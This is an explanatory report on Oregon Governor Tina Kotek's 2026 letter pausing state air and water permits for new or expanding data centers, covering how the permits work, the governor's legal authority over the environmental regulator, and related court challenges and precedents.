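# Oregon Governor Tina Kotek's 2026 pause on data center permits: legal authority, court challenge and the Legislature's response

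## What did Governor Kotek order in October 2026?

On 9 October 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek wrote to the director of the state's environmental regulator and told her to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most large data centers cannot be built without those permits, so the pause holds back most of the industry's growth in the state for almost nine months. Since August, Kotek had been saying she could not impose a statewide moratorium (a temporary ban on new development) unless the Legislature acted. In November, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, in the part of eastern Oregon where Amazon has many of its largest facilities, asked a court to make the regulator resume processing permits, arguing that Kotek had overstepped her authority.

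### Data centers, the regulator and the governor's tools

*DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development*, from Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, defines data centers as secure, warehouse-style buildings that store and process digital information. Their computers run around the clock and give off heat, which operators often remove with water. They also need backup power, usually from diesel generators. Pollution regulators are involved because of the exhaust and the used water. Staff of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) gave separate presentations on the two in 2026. Loyd's *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* covered the sources of air pollution, and Kucinski's *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* covered groundwater, cooling water and the federal Clean Water Act.

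Oregon has approximately 130 data centers, according to *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (Dake, 2026). The largest are called "hyperscale", which typically means more than 100 megawatts of power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Amazon has more than a dozen hyperscale centers in Morrow and Umatilla Counties, the public broadcaster OPB reported in *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Companies come for the mild climate, fairly cheap electricity, lack of a sales tax and property tax breaks. Those breaks will cost at least $450 million this year, according to *The Oregonian*. The head of the Legislative Revenue Office told lawmakers that the figure was "pretty close", News From The States reported.

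DEQ issues the state's air and water pollution permits, including some that federal law requires. An appointed board, the Environmental Quality Commission, makes DEQ's rules and oversees the department. The director, Leah Feldon, reports to the commission in writing, as in the *Director's Report* (2025), a memorandum for its December 2025 meeting. Kotek addressed her October letter to Feldon.

A governor who wants an agency to change course can choose from several instruments, which differ in who makes them and whom they bind. The Legislature passes statutes, which bind everyone. An agency makes rules, which are statements of general application that carry out law or policy, and it must normally give the public notice and a chance to comment first. An executive order is a formal, numbered document that the governor signs and publishes, usually to instruct the executive branch. A directive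 letter is less formal than any of these and is simply a letter from the governor giving an official an instruction.

Kotek had used such a letter before, when she wrote to the director of the Oregon Department of Transportation "to direct you to postpone the effective date of the planned layoffs" and gave a new date and a reason (Kotek, 2025). That letter concerned staffing inside one agency. The October letter has the same form, but it affects companies, cities and counties with applications before the state.

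New York's governor imposed a similar pause more formally in July 2026, through Executive Order No. 62. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary for clients, the order requires the state's environmental agency to suspend certain discretionary approvals for data centers that use, or can use, 50 megawatts or more. It covers approvals that were pending or incomplete on 14 July and lasts until another agency finishes an environmental impact study. News accounts of Kotek's letter mention no such size threshold and no study whose completion would end the pause.

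### From a land sale in Salem to a statewide pause

Kotek first intervened over a single site. In late July 2026, residents of Salem, the state capital, learned that California developers planned a $5 billion data center in the southeast of the city, and they complained angrily at a city council meeting. The site included about 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center that the state had contracted to sell. On 30 July, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services, which held the contract for the state, to terminate it. The Oregon Governor's Office, in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*, presented this as managing state assets in the public interest. Dake reported the same day that it was unclear whether Kotek had the power to stop the project, or even whether the step fully cancelled the land deal.

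Three days before that, Hillsboro had become the first Oregon city to stop taking new land-use applications for data centers, for 120 days. In August Kotek endorsed local moratoriums like Hillsboro's. Her office's announcement, *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, includes a sentence that her opponents can now quote against her: "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". She wanted cities and counties to act while her Data Center Advisory Committee, which she had convened in January, finished its work and the Legislature considered a new law.

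Kotek then announced the state-land pause on 8 September to several hundred people at a rally against data centers outside the Capitol, where she also called on the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027. According to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, every state agency had to stop work on "unapproved requests" to buy, lease or rent state property for a data center, to cross it under an easement or right-of-way, or to get a land-use permit for it. The pause covers only "unapproved" requests, so it does not affect deals that an agency had already approved. It runs through 1 July 2027, or until statewide action by the Governor's Office or the Legislature directs otherwise.

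In a letter quoted by Willamette Week in *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026), Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, told agency heads to "pause work immediately" on any pending discussion or request. She also told them to report doubtful cases and send a status report by 14 September. The governor's staff did not yet know how many projects the order affected, and a spokesman said the reports would help them find out.

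The September order seems to have affected few or no current projects. By mid-October, Kotek's office was saying that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), a report by the Oregon Capital Chronicle carried in The Corvallis Advocate. Officials in eastern Oregon had expected the order to have little effect, as Sierra (2026) reported two days after the rally in *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*. For current projects, the order was mostly a statement of position, and it did little to affect the private campuses where data centers were being built.

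Kotek's remarks to the crowd that day about the limits of her power matter more now than the order itself. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said, as quoted in KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). Willamette Week also took her to mean that the order was as close to a moratorium as her tools allowed. A month later she went much further. No new statute had passed in between, though existing law might explain the change.

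Kotek went further in a letter to DEQ on Friday 9 October 2026. She was replying to an update on the department's air permitting process, sent to her on 6 October, according to OPB, which got the exchange from her office. Her letter also covered water permits and cities' and counties' wastewater. DEQ had been working on its air permitting for some time. In November 2025 its staff briefed a House committee on "Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives", and Teverbaugh later answered legislators' questions in *Follow up on Questions asked November 17, 2025*.

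Kotek did not announce the letter. The public learned of it on Tuesday 13 October, when Oregon Rural Action, a La Grande nonprofit that campaigns for a three-year moratorium, shared it by email. That evening Kotek had her last debate with her Republican challenger, Christine Drazan, who had been attacking her over data centers for weeks. The same day, Kotek issued and publicized an executive order on health care costs. Why she kept quiet about the letter is unclear, since data centers poll badly in Oregon and the pause would seem a useful answer to Drazan.

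### The terms of the letter

The main instruction is to pause all air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. McNamara (2026), in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*, lists the four types that Kotek specified:

- National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System permits, which federal law requires for discharges into rivers and other surface water
- Water Pollution Control Facilities permits, Oregon's own permits for wastewater that goes onto or into the ground
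- Air Contaminant Discharge Permits, the state air permits that data centers need mainly because of their generators
- Title V permits, the federal operating permits for larger sources of air pollution

Together, these cover the usual ways a data center gets permission to pollute air or water. According to McNamara, the pause applies to permits relevant to "construction and/or operation". On a natural reading, that includes a data center that is already built but still lacks a permit it needs to run.

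"Expanding" may matter more than "new" in the phrase "new or expanding". Amazon's sites in eastern Oregon are campuses, and a company can add to a campus for years. If the letter covered only new sites, much of that growth could continue. A new building with its own generators surely counts as expansion. It is less clear whether replacing an old generator with a somewhat larger one does, or a routine renewal that includes a small equipment change. DEQ staff will have to decide case by case unless Kotek or Feldon defines the term.

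Kotek also told DEQ to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. A data center that sends its used cooling water into a city sewer may not need its own discharge permit, because the city treats the water and holds the permit. Without this instruction, a company could have avoided the pause on water permits by connecting to a local sewer system.

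It is also the clause that directly affects local governments. A city that renews its permit only to keep treating household sewage should fall outside it, since the instruction concerns renewals and changes that accommodate data centers. The wording is less clear about a treatment plant that serves both households and a data center.

Press accounts also differ on whether Kotek told DEQ to stop issuing permits, pause approving them or pause applications. If DEQ only stops issuing permits, it can still review applications and have them nearly ready by July, but if it stops processing them, a backlog builds up. DEQ has taken a middle course. Its staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage and then stop, a spokesperson told OPB for *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

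The pause ends on 1 July 2027, the same day as the state-land pause. The Legislature convenes in January, so lawmakers could write permanent rules while both pauses are in effect. The September announcement included a way for the Governor's Office or the Legislature to end the state-land pause sooner. Accounts of the October letter mention no similar provision, though the governor could presumably withdraw her instruction.

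Kotek said the "time limited pause" would let her "evaluate and digest" the Advisory Committee's coming recommendations and make room for "policy and/or regulatory reforms" that the Legislature might take up in 2027 with her support. Both reasons concern timing. In the passage that both OPB and The Corvallis Advocate quote, she does not claim that any application is deficient, that any data center has broken its emission limits, or that the air around Boardman or Umatilla can take no more exhaust. A regulator would normally need a reason of that kind to deny a permit.

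Nor do these accounts mention a statute that Kotek invoked. That is weak evidence about her legal basis, since reporters often leave citations out.

The two pauses compare as follows.

| | State-land pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Instrument | Direction to every state agency, with a letter from the governor's chief of staff to agency heads | Letter from the governor to the director of DEQ |
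| What stops | Unapproved requests to use, lease or buy state property for data centers | Air and water permits for new or expanding data centers; city and county wastewater permit renewals or changes that accommodate them |
| Whose land | The state's | Anyone's, public or private |
| End date | 1 July 2027, or when the governor or Legislature directs otherwise | 1 July 2027 |

The biggest difference is in the row on land. In July and September, Kotek was acting for the state as a property owner, which can generally decline to sell or lease. In October, she was directing the state as a regulator, which must follow the laws on handling other people's applications.

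### What the letter leaves alone

The trade publication DCD, in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* (2026), called the result a "de facto" moratorium. The qualifier is accurate because Kotek did not ban data center construction. Developers can still build if they already hold the necessary permits or if their project needs none of the four permits. She revoked no permits, and existing data centers can keep running.

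She did not deny any applications either, so they remain undecided. The best-known is for a hyperscale facility that Amazon wants to build in Boardman, in Morrow County. Its air permit was under review when the letter came out, and 700 people had signed a petition for a public hearing on it. According to Oregon Rural Action, Feldon will make the final decision on the permit.

Other data center policy is unchanged. Cities and counties still have a say over land use, whether they want to approve projects or, like Hillsboro, hold them off. The property tax breaks remain. The 2025 POWER Act still governs electricity prices, and according to the Governor's Office, it has already led to a 29% rate increase for data centers and lower rates for Portland General Electric's other customers.

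Kaleb Lay, policy director of Oregon Rural Action, which helped publicize the letter, told OPB that data center development would now pause until the Legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be".

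## How does withholding environmental permits stop a data center?

DEQ's power over data center construction comes more from permits for backup generators than from permits for used cooling water. Almost every large site has generators that need an air permit, but whether it also needs a state water permit depends on where it sends its used water.

### Why the generators need a permit

When the grid fails, a large data center switches to batteries, which last about ten minutes, and then starts its diesel generators. *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes sites with dozens and sometimes hundreds of generators, each the size of a train car. Hospitals and grocery stores have diesel backup too, but on a much smaller scale. The generators at Amazon's 14 campuses around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla have a combined rating of about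 3,700 megawatts, compared with 18 megawatts for those at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system.

Loyd, a regional air quality manager at DEQ, said in July 2026 that Oregon had 39 permitted data center campuses with 2,482 large generators and 6,328 megawatts of backup capacity. The average campus had about 64 generators and 162 megawatts. In 2012 the whole state had 135 megawatts.

These generators seldom run. According to Loyd, operators typically test each one for 30 minutes every two weeks and run a longer load test once a year. The short tests add up to about 13 hours a year, close to the 12 that Amazon reports. Jim Doherty, a former Morrow County commissioner, told Sierra that Amazon was running its generators far more than that. At least one case supports his claim. DEQ cited Amazon for running an emergency engine in Hermiston for more than 50 hours a year outside emergencies,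 according to Elkhorn Media Group's *DEQ fines Amazon Web Services* (2025). The general limit for testing and other non-emergency use is 100 hours a year, and most permits set a lower one.

Air regulators also consider a site's "potential to emit", which is how much it could emit if it ran its equipment hard. A site that could emit 100 tons a year of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides is normally a "major source" and needs a Title V permit. According to Oregon DEQ, most data centers in the state use engines that meet the federal Tier 2 standard and have no pollution controls. For large engines, the standard allows about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, an average Oregon campus running every generator at full power would emit a little over a ton an hour and pass 100 tons in less than four days.

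Operators stay out of the major category by accepting binding limits on operating hours or fuel use. DEQ then treats the site as a "synthetic minor" source, which is minor because of its permit limits rather than the size of its equipment. All of Oregon's data centers are synthetic minor sources, and Loyd counted no major sources among them. The permits cap each campus's yearly emissions and each generator's emission rate. Ehrlich put the usual fuel limit at around 700,000 gallons a year per campus.

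The Title V permits on Kotek's list therefore probably affect no current data center. Including them keeps companies from trying to avoid the pause by applying as major sources. Nearly all the practical effect comes from the Air Contaminant Discharge Permit, which covers both construction and operation for minor sources, according to Oregon DEQ's *Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives* (2025). A company therefore cannot build the campus before it has the air permit.

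The air permit is a slightly odd one to use for this purpose because it mostly covers routine testing. According to one DEQ notice, reprinted in the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*, the permit regulates emissions during maintenance checks, readiness tests and other approved non-emergency use. DEQ does not regulate emergency running at minor sources, except that a site's total emissions for the year must stay under 100 tons. Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that Amazon would probably burn more than its permitted fuel in a long blackout, and "we're not going to stop that". The state therefore has a lot of control over whether a campus gets built while it withholds the permit, but once it issues the permit it has rather little control over emissions during the blackouts that worry its own regulators most.

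### Where the water goes

DEQ has four main permits for a data center that disposes of its own cooling water. Kucinski, the department's deputy water quality administrator, set them out by destination and daily volume:

| Destination | Volume per day | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Up to 25,000 gallons | Water Pollution Control Facilities, general permit |
| Land | More than 25,000 gallons | Water Pollution Control Facilities, individual permit |
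| River or other surface water | Up to 500,000 gallons | National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, general permit |
| River or other surface water | More than 500,000 gallons | National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, individual permit |

DEQ writes an individual permit for one site, while a general permit is a standard set of terms that many similar facilities can use. Because the general permit already exists, it is unclear whether DEQ "issues" a permit when it lets another data center sign up. Press accounts of Kotek's letter do not distinguish between general and individual permits.

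Construction stormwater raises the same problem. Federal law requires a permit for most building sites of an acre or more if rain can carry mud from them into rivers or streams, and DEQ usually covers these sites under a general permit. This is a National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System permit, so a literal reading of the letter would include it. The pause could then stop a project before land is cleared. However, press accounts do not mention stormwater, and a site in a dry area that keeps all its runoff may not need the permit.

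Many data centers send their water to a city sewer instead. Kucinski named Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla as cities that take it. The city grants permission after considering the water's volume and heat and any extra treatment. If the city's treatment plant has room under its existing permit, the city can presumably accept a new data center's water without asking DEQ for anything, and the letter's instruction on city wastewater permits would not apply.

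The pause on water permits therefore has more gaps than the pause on air permits, but it can still apply to work at a campus that is already running. The Hermiston site that DEQ cited over its engine held both a water permit and an air permit, and the department fined Amazon $10,400 in part for starting a new wastewater pond without approval.

### From application to decision

For a new data center, an air permit application goes through roughly these stages:

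1. The company files online and pays the fees. It submits the permit application, an assessment of the health risks from toxic pollutants, and an analysis of whether its emissions would breach federal air quality standards.
2. DEQ staff check that the submissions are complete and verify the emissions figures.
3. Staff write a draft permit, with limits on emissions and on hours or fuel.
4. DEQ publishes the draft and invites comments. It may also hold a hearing.
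5. DEQ considers the comments and issues or refuses the permit.

The health assessment is part of Cleaner Air Oregon, a state program that regulates toxic emissions according to the risk to people nearby. Residents can follow each step of the assessment for one Boardman site on Oregon DEQ's web page *Amazon Data Services*. The public notice is also routine. The East Oregonian's *Oregon DEQ seeks public input on proposed air quality permit* reports that DEQ spokesman Antony Sparrow said the department gives notice of all permit actions, modifications and renewals.

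Since 2025, DEQ has offered a faster route to companies that fit their generators with a full set of pollution controls. These companies can skip site-specific computer modeling if their scheduled testing emits less than 50 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, which they might manage by running only two engines at a time. DEQ had issued no permits this way by July 2026, although Loyd reported growing interest. Older engines without controls keep running during the pause. Press accounts of Kotek's letter mention no exemption for cleaner sites, so companies willing to install the equipment DEQ wants must apparently wait too.

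The pause takes effect between the third and fifth stages, since staff stop work once a draft reaches public comment. It is not entirely clear from Sparrow's account to OPB whether DEQ would publish a newly finished draft and collect comments on it or set it aside, but DEQ would not issue a permit in either case.

How much time a company loses depends on how far along its application was. If the application would not have reached public comment before July 2027 anyway, the company loses no time, at least if DEQ keeps drafting at its normal speed. A company whose draft is ready this winter loses months. If DEQ has not yet taken comments on that draft, it must still do so after the pause ends, so the company will wait beyond 1 July.

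DEQ was already slow before the pause. Teverbaugh told legislators that 71% of its operating permits for minor sources were up to date in September 2025, short of the 80% target. In February 2022, Amazon Data Services, the subsidiary that owns Amazon's sites in the area, applied for a change at an existing data center in Boardman. In March 2025, DEQ asked for comments on a permit change at an Amazon site in Boardman. Both sites had permits dated 27 August 2021, so they are probably the same place. If the application was also the same, it took three years to reach the comment stage, where staff now stop. A nine-month pause is short compared with a review of that length, but new campuses may move faster because DEQ has a team of permit writers who give them priority.

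### Amazon's application in Boardman

In early September 2026, DEQ opened public comment on its draft air permit for Amazon's proposed hyperscale facility in Boardman, Sierra reported. So when Kotek wrote her letter on 9 October, staff had finished the draft, but DEQ had not decided whether to issue the permit. Residents had sent dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, in addition to the petition with 700 signatures, according to Oregon Rural Action's account in The Corvallis Advocate.

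That account, from mid-October, is the latest public information on the permit. Neither DEQ nor the press had reported a hearing, decision or withdrawal by early December. If staff are doing what Sparrow described, the application is on hold, with a draft written and comments received. It should be among the first that DEQ can decide in July, although a hearing would add time.

Amazon may already have the county's permission to build there. Beaver (2026) reported that Morrow County's planning commission approved an Amazon campus called PDX 154, just east of the Boardman Airport, on 31 March. The plans covered 816,000 square feet of buildings, and the commissioners attached conditions on stormwater, wastewater and lighting. This could well be the same project, but the news reports on the air permit do not name the site, so the link is a guess.

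A company with zoning approval still cannot build a hyperscale data center without an air permit. In September David Sykes, the chair of the county's board of commissioners, said that decisions about data centers on private land were up to local government, and that is still true of zoning.

### What can still go ahead

Companies can keep building what DEQ has already permitted, which may be a lot. Loyd's chart of backup capacity counts generators by the year DEQ permitted them, so some of the 6,328 megawatts may not have been built yet. The city of Umatilla had four data centers in July and three more in development, according to Ehrlich, who did not report how many of those three had permits.

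Some changes at permitted sites also need no new permit. Amazon Data Services explained in *30-0086 (PDX130) Generator Modeled Location Change Project*, a letter to DEQ about moving generators at a site in Umatilla, that its permit required a new risk assessment if a physical change might increase the health risk. The company had to apply for a permit modification only if the new assessment called for different permit conditions. Presumably, an operator can still rearrange a campus under such terms but can't add a building full of generators.

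Withholding permits may not stop small data centers. A server room with one or two generators may not need an air permit, but Loyd's presentation gives no size below which a site is exempt. OPB reported only that most "hyperscalers" could not build without the permits, so smaller facilities might be able to. In principle, a large site could also avoid the air permit by doing without diesel, but it would need far more than ten minutes of battery storage to get through a long blackout.

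Copia Power has applied to Morrow County to build a 237-megawatt battery storage site about six miles from Irrigon, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026). County Commissioner Gus Peterson hopes it will let data centers rely less on diesel generators. The county was still reviewing the application in early November.

Local land-use work on data centers continues too. On 5 November, almost four weeks after Kotek's letter, Morrow County planning staff and Amazon representatives put up displays at an event in Boardman to explain how a data center works and how a company gets one approved and zoned. During the pause, a developer can pursue local approvals while DEQ drafts the air permit, and have both nearly ready by July.

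Nobody has published the number of applications that the pause affects. DEQ wrote in 2025 that Oregon had "over 40" data centers permitted or proposed, and Loyd counted 39 permitted campuses a year later. The small gap between these counts may not reflect the number of new campuses awaiting permits, because the counts may use different definitions. Neither shows how many existing campuses have applied to expand. In a statement quoted in OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026), Kotek's office referred to "certain air and water permits" without listing them. Amazon's warning that the pause would halt billions of dollars in planned investment is hard to check without knowing which projects were waiting for a permit and how soon they would have received one.

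## What power does Oregon's governor have over the environmental regulator?

Oregon's governor has a lot of influence over the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) but little express authority to give it orders. By statute, the department answers to the Environmental Quality Commission, whose members the governor appoints and can remove. Oregon courts do not seem to have decided whether she can instruct DEQ's director directly when there is no emergency.

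### What Kotek said about her own authority

Before October, Kotek's office described the limits of her power in almost the same words each time. In early August 2026, it wrote that the state "lacks authority" to impose a statewide moratorium. When it announced the state-land pause in September, it added the word "currently" and presented the pause as a step "within the state's control". It described the October letter differently. In a statement that OPB published on 22 October, it said Kotek had directed DEQ to pause certain permits "within the agency's administrative authority".

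Taken literally, these statements are consistent, because a governor could lack the power to impose a statewide moratorium and still be able to bring about a permit pause. A moratorium would be a law against building data centers that binds landowners, cities and counties. The pause binds one agency, and a developer who already has the permits can keep building.

The office also shifted from citing the state's authority in August to citing the agency's in October. It did not claim that the governor herself has any power over permits. The October claim is narrower and probably easier to defend, but it depends entirely on whether DEQ may hold back a whole class of applications.

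At the September rally, Kotek said the state-land order was what she could do "right now". If she could also have paused permits that day, her remark was at best incomplete. Her lawyers may not yet have looked at DEQ's permits, or DEQ's update of 6 October may have given her the idea of a pause. Her office's published statements do not explain the change.

A judge would not have to accept any of these statements, because a governor's powers do not depend on whether she claims or denies them. Opponents could use her earlier statements mainly as evidence that the letter does in practice what she had said only the Legislature could do.

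### What the constitution provides

The Oregon Constitution gives the governor the state's chief executive power (Article V, section 1) and requires the governor to "take care that the Laws be faithfully executed" (Article V, section 10). Article III, section 1 divides the government into three branches and bars officials in one branch from exercising the functions of another. It describes the governor's branch as "the Executive, including the administrative". Article I, section 22 allows only the Legislative Assembly to authorize the suspension of laws.

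Kotek can rely on Article V and on the phrase about administration. If DEQ is part of the executive branch, and the governor heads that branch and must see that it carries out the laws, then she must have some say in how DEQ does its work. But the duty to execute the laws faithfully can also count against her, because the permit statutes are laws too, and an order to stop processing applications under them looks a lot like an order not to execute them.

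It is less clear whether the pause violates the separation of powers. According to *Chapter § 12.4* of a legal treatise on the Oregon Constitution, one branch goes too far if it places an undue burden on another or exercises its essential functions. The Legislature's essential function is making law, which it shares with voters through initiatives and referendums. A governor who declared data centers illegal would be making law, but Kotek only told an agency to wait until the Legislature had met. She could argue that she was protecting lawmakers' ability to choose. Her opponents can reply that stopping an industry's permits for almost nine months is the kind of choice lawmakers are supposed to make, and that Kotek was already asking them to make it.

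The ban on suspending laws may be the most serious constitutional problem for the pause. Exempting data centers from air permits would plainly have suspended a law. Kotek instead left the permit requirement in place but gave companies no way to satisfy it. Whether that counts as suspending a law depends on what the permit statutes require of DEQ. If they oblige the department to decide applications, the letter lifts that obligation for one industry. If they leave the timing to the department, it is hard to identify a law that Kotek suspended. This analysis is based on the clause's wording, and no court is known to have applied the clause to the pause.

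Past decisions give very little guidance on a governor's power to direct agencies. The Oregon Legislature's *Article V*, an official list of court decisions and attorney general opinions on that article of the state constitution, includes none on the subject. The only case listed under section 1 concerns extradition, and the only one under section 10, from 1980, concerns the legal protection for people who ask an official to investigate a suspected crime. The attorney general opinions deal with special sessions and the passage of bills.

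The list does include one case about a governor's power to delay something. In *Haugen v. Kitzhaber* (2013), the Oregon Supreme Court held that a governor could grant a reprieve, which postpones a criminal sentence, without setting an end date. But the constitution expressly gives the governor the power to grant reprieves and has no similar provision for permits, so the case gives Kotek little support.

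### Who DEQ answers to

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468* (2023), part of the Oregon Revised Statutes, contains most of the law on DEQ's chain of command. The governor appoints the five members of the Environmental Quality Commission to four-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them. The statute lists no grounds that she must show. The commission appoints DEQ's director, who holds office "at the pleasure of the commission". On the face of the statute, the governor can neither appoint nor dismiss the director.

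The State of Oregon's list of appointment requirements shows that the governor appoints the director of the Department of Energy, with Senate confirmation. The same list shows that the commission appointed DEQ's director, Leah Feldon, with no Senate vote. The Legislature evidently could have put DEQ's director directly under the governor too, but chose not to.

The commission also controls policy. Chapter 468 directs it to establish "the policies for the operation of" DEQ, and the department and its director work "subject to policy direction by" the commission. Oregon DEQ's *EQC Members* web page calls the commission the department's "policy and rule-making board". DEQ issues the permits under rules and standards that the commission adopts.

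The permit sections give the governor no role and limit DEQ's reasons for refusing a permit. The department can refuse if it finds, for example, that the applicant made a false statement, broke the conditions of a permit or violated environmental law, but not because the governor wants time to review policy. The director must approve the refusal, and the applicant can contest it in a formal hearing. Kotek's letter delays decisions rather than refusing permits, which avoids those limits if DEQ may lawfully delay decisions for a policy review.

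There is a decent argument that Kotek wrote to the wrong person. If she wanted a new policy on data center permits, the statutory power to set one belonged to the commission. News accounts of the pause mention no vote by the commissioners before or after the letter.

In practice, the commission does little to limit the governor's influence over DEQ. *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments* (Porter, 2026), a memo to a Senate committee, lists the five members as Donegan, Gravatt, Moynahan, Tanner and Webb. Kotek has probably appointed or reappointed all of them, since terms last four years and every ordinary term now running began after she took office in January 2023.

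She could also replace the commissioners. Oregon Legislative Committee Services' *Executive Appointments Legislative Review* (2017) describes them as serving "at the pleasure of the Governor". It lists three new appointees, a majority of the commission, all due to start on 3 May 2017 in the middle of other people's terms. The document gives no reason for the vacancies, but it shows how quickly the commission can change. A governor determined to pause permits could appoint commissioners who agreed with her, and they could replace a director who disagreed.

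The formal chain of authority still matters because it affects whose decision the pause is. Feldon must administer the state's environmental laws, subject to the commission's policies. If she agreed with Kotek's letter and decided to hold the applications, the decision was hers, and a court would ask whether a director may make it. If she held them only because she thought she had to obey, a court might also ask whether the governor could give the order.

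The public evidence slightly suggests that DEQ is obeying the governor. DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB that staff stop work on draft permits because they are following the governor's order. But this is a reporter's paraphrase of a spokesperson, and it may not reflect the department's legal position.

### Land, permits and emergencies

Kotek's moves in July and September relied on the state's rights as a landowner. States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026) reports that she told the September rally the state-land pause applied "everywhere in Oregon where the state owns the land". Such a pause can have little effect. According to the same article, after Kotek blocked the use of state land in Salem, the developers submitted plans for a data center on private land, just before the city council met to consider a moratorium.

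The September order also had a chain-of-command problem, because it went to every state agency, including those whose directors answer to a commission, such as DEQ and the Department of Fish and Wildlife. But hardly anyone was in a position to complain, since nobody was entitled to the state's property.

The October letter needs more legal support than the September order because a permit applicant is in a stronger position. A company that applies for an air permit usually wants to build on land it already controls, and the law sets out what the company must show. The state cannot turn the company away just because the state would rather not deal with data centers.

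Kotek would have had much more power over DEQ if she had declared an emergency. The state's emergency law, as quoted by OPB (2021), then gives the governor "complete authority over all executive agencies of state government". The governor also gains police powers within the area she names.

Kotek had already used the emergency law to override a DEQ permit in the same two counties where Amazon has most of its campuses. In January 2025, during an unusually wet winter, the Port of Morrow expected to run out of storage for the wastewater it takes from food processors and other industrial plants. Its DEQ permit restricted how much it could spread on fields in the winter months. According to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Declares State of Emergency Due to Risk of Economic Shutdown*, the port might have had to stop accepting wastewater, which would have closed plants and put potentially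 thousands of people out of work.

Kotek therefore signed Executive Order 25-02, citing ORS 401.165, the statute on declaring emergencies. The order waived four conditions of the port's permit on certain fields from 15 January to 28 February. It covered two counties and lasted about six weeks. The October letter applies statewide for almost nine months, and no account of it mentions an emergency.

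In 2025, when Kotek wanted DEQ to depart from a permit's terms, she used a formal order that cited a specific statute. Waiving the conditions of a permit already in force is a bigger legal step than delaying a new one, but the comparison is still awkward for Kotek because the earlier order suggests that her office did not think a letter to the director was enough for every purpose.

Environmental groups criticized the 2025 order. In Food & Water Watch's *Groups Argue Governor was Misled in Decision to Allow Increased Pollution* (2025), 26 organizations and leaders argued that Kotek may have relied on inaccurate information from the port. They asked her to rescind the order and declare a public health emergency over nitrate in the area's drinking water, a declaration residents had sought for years. Oregon Rural Action's director, Kristin Anderson Ostrom, complained that polluters who asked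 for an emergency declaration got one "within weeks".

Oregon Rural Action also helped organize the September 2026 rally against data centers. States Newsroom reported that people there shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency. She did not take up the suggestion.

Declaring an emergency would have settled whether Kotek had authority over DEQ, because the emergency law clearly gives it to the governor. But she would have had to identify the emergency, and the situation was not one in the ordinary sense of the word. Data centers have been spreading in eastern Oregon for years, and she wanted the permit pause so that she and the Legislature could consider new policy.

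Kotek might still have survived a lawsuit. Courts were fairly generous to her predecessor, Kate Brown, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Oregon Supreme Court ordered a Baker County judge to vacate an injunction against Brown's emergency orders (Wilson and VanderHart, 2020, *Oregon Supreme Court rules against churches challenging COVID-19 restrictions*). In a separate case, three Republican legislators and a businessman argued that the emergency statutes themselves violated the state constitution, and the state replied that they had no standing, meaning no sufficient legal stake in the outcome (*Decision and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motions for Summary Judgment*). The judge agreed with the state on standing in February 2021. These cases concerned a deadly epidemic, so it is hard to know how much a court would defer to the governor in an emergency over diesel generators.

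Chapter 468 contains a narrower emergency power. When pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to people's health, DEQ must order the polluter to stop if the governor directs it to. The order lasts up to ten days, and the governor can renew it. This power would not help with most of the applications now on hold, because they are for data centers that have not been built and so are not polluting.

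### Governor Brown's climate order

Brown gave DEQ a much larger instruction in March 2020, and the lawsuits that followed are the closest thing to a precedent for Kotek's letter. Just after a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions failed again in the Legislature, Brown issued Executive Order 20-04, which set a goal of cutting the state's emissions by 45% from 1990 levels and directed agencies to use their powers to pursue it. By August, DEQ and the Public Utility Commission had updated their plans for carrying out the order and a coalition of opponents had sued, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Oregon Climate Action Update* (2020).

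The Climate Litigation Database describes *Space Age Fuel, Inc. v. Brown* as a constitutional challenge to Governor Kate Brown's order. The plaintiffs argued that Brown had violated the separation of powers by ordering agencies to pursue goals from bills the Legislature had declined to pass. Kotek's position is a little stronger on this point, because the Legislature has not yet voted on the moratorium she wants.

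Marion County Judge Daniel Wren ruled against the plaintiffs in November 2020 without deciding whether Brown had exceeded her authority. He explained that even if she had, "the executive agencies under the Governor's authority could still proceed" with emissions rules (OPB, 2020). He also noted that the plaintiffs had sued none of the agencies, only the governor. The law firm Lane Powell's *Oregon Gov Kate Browns Executive Order to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions* describes this as a ruling on standing. The Legislature had already authorized the agencies to adopt such rules.

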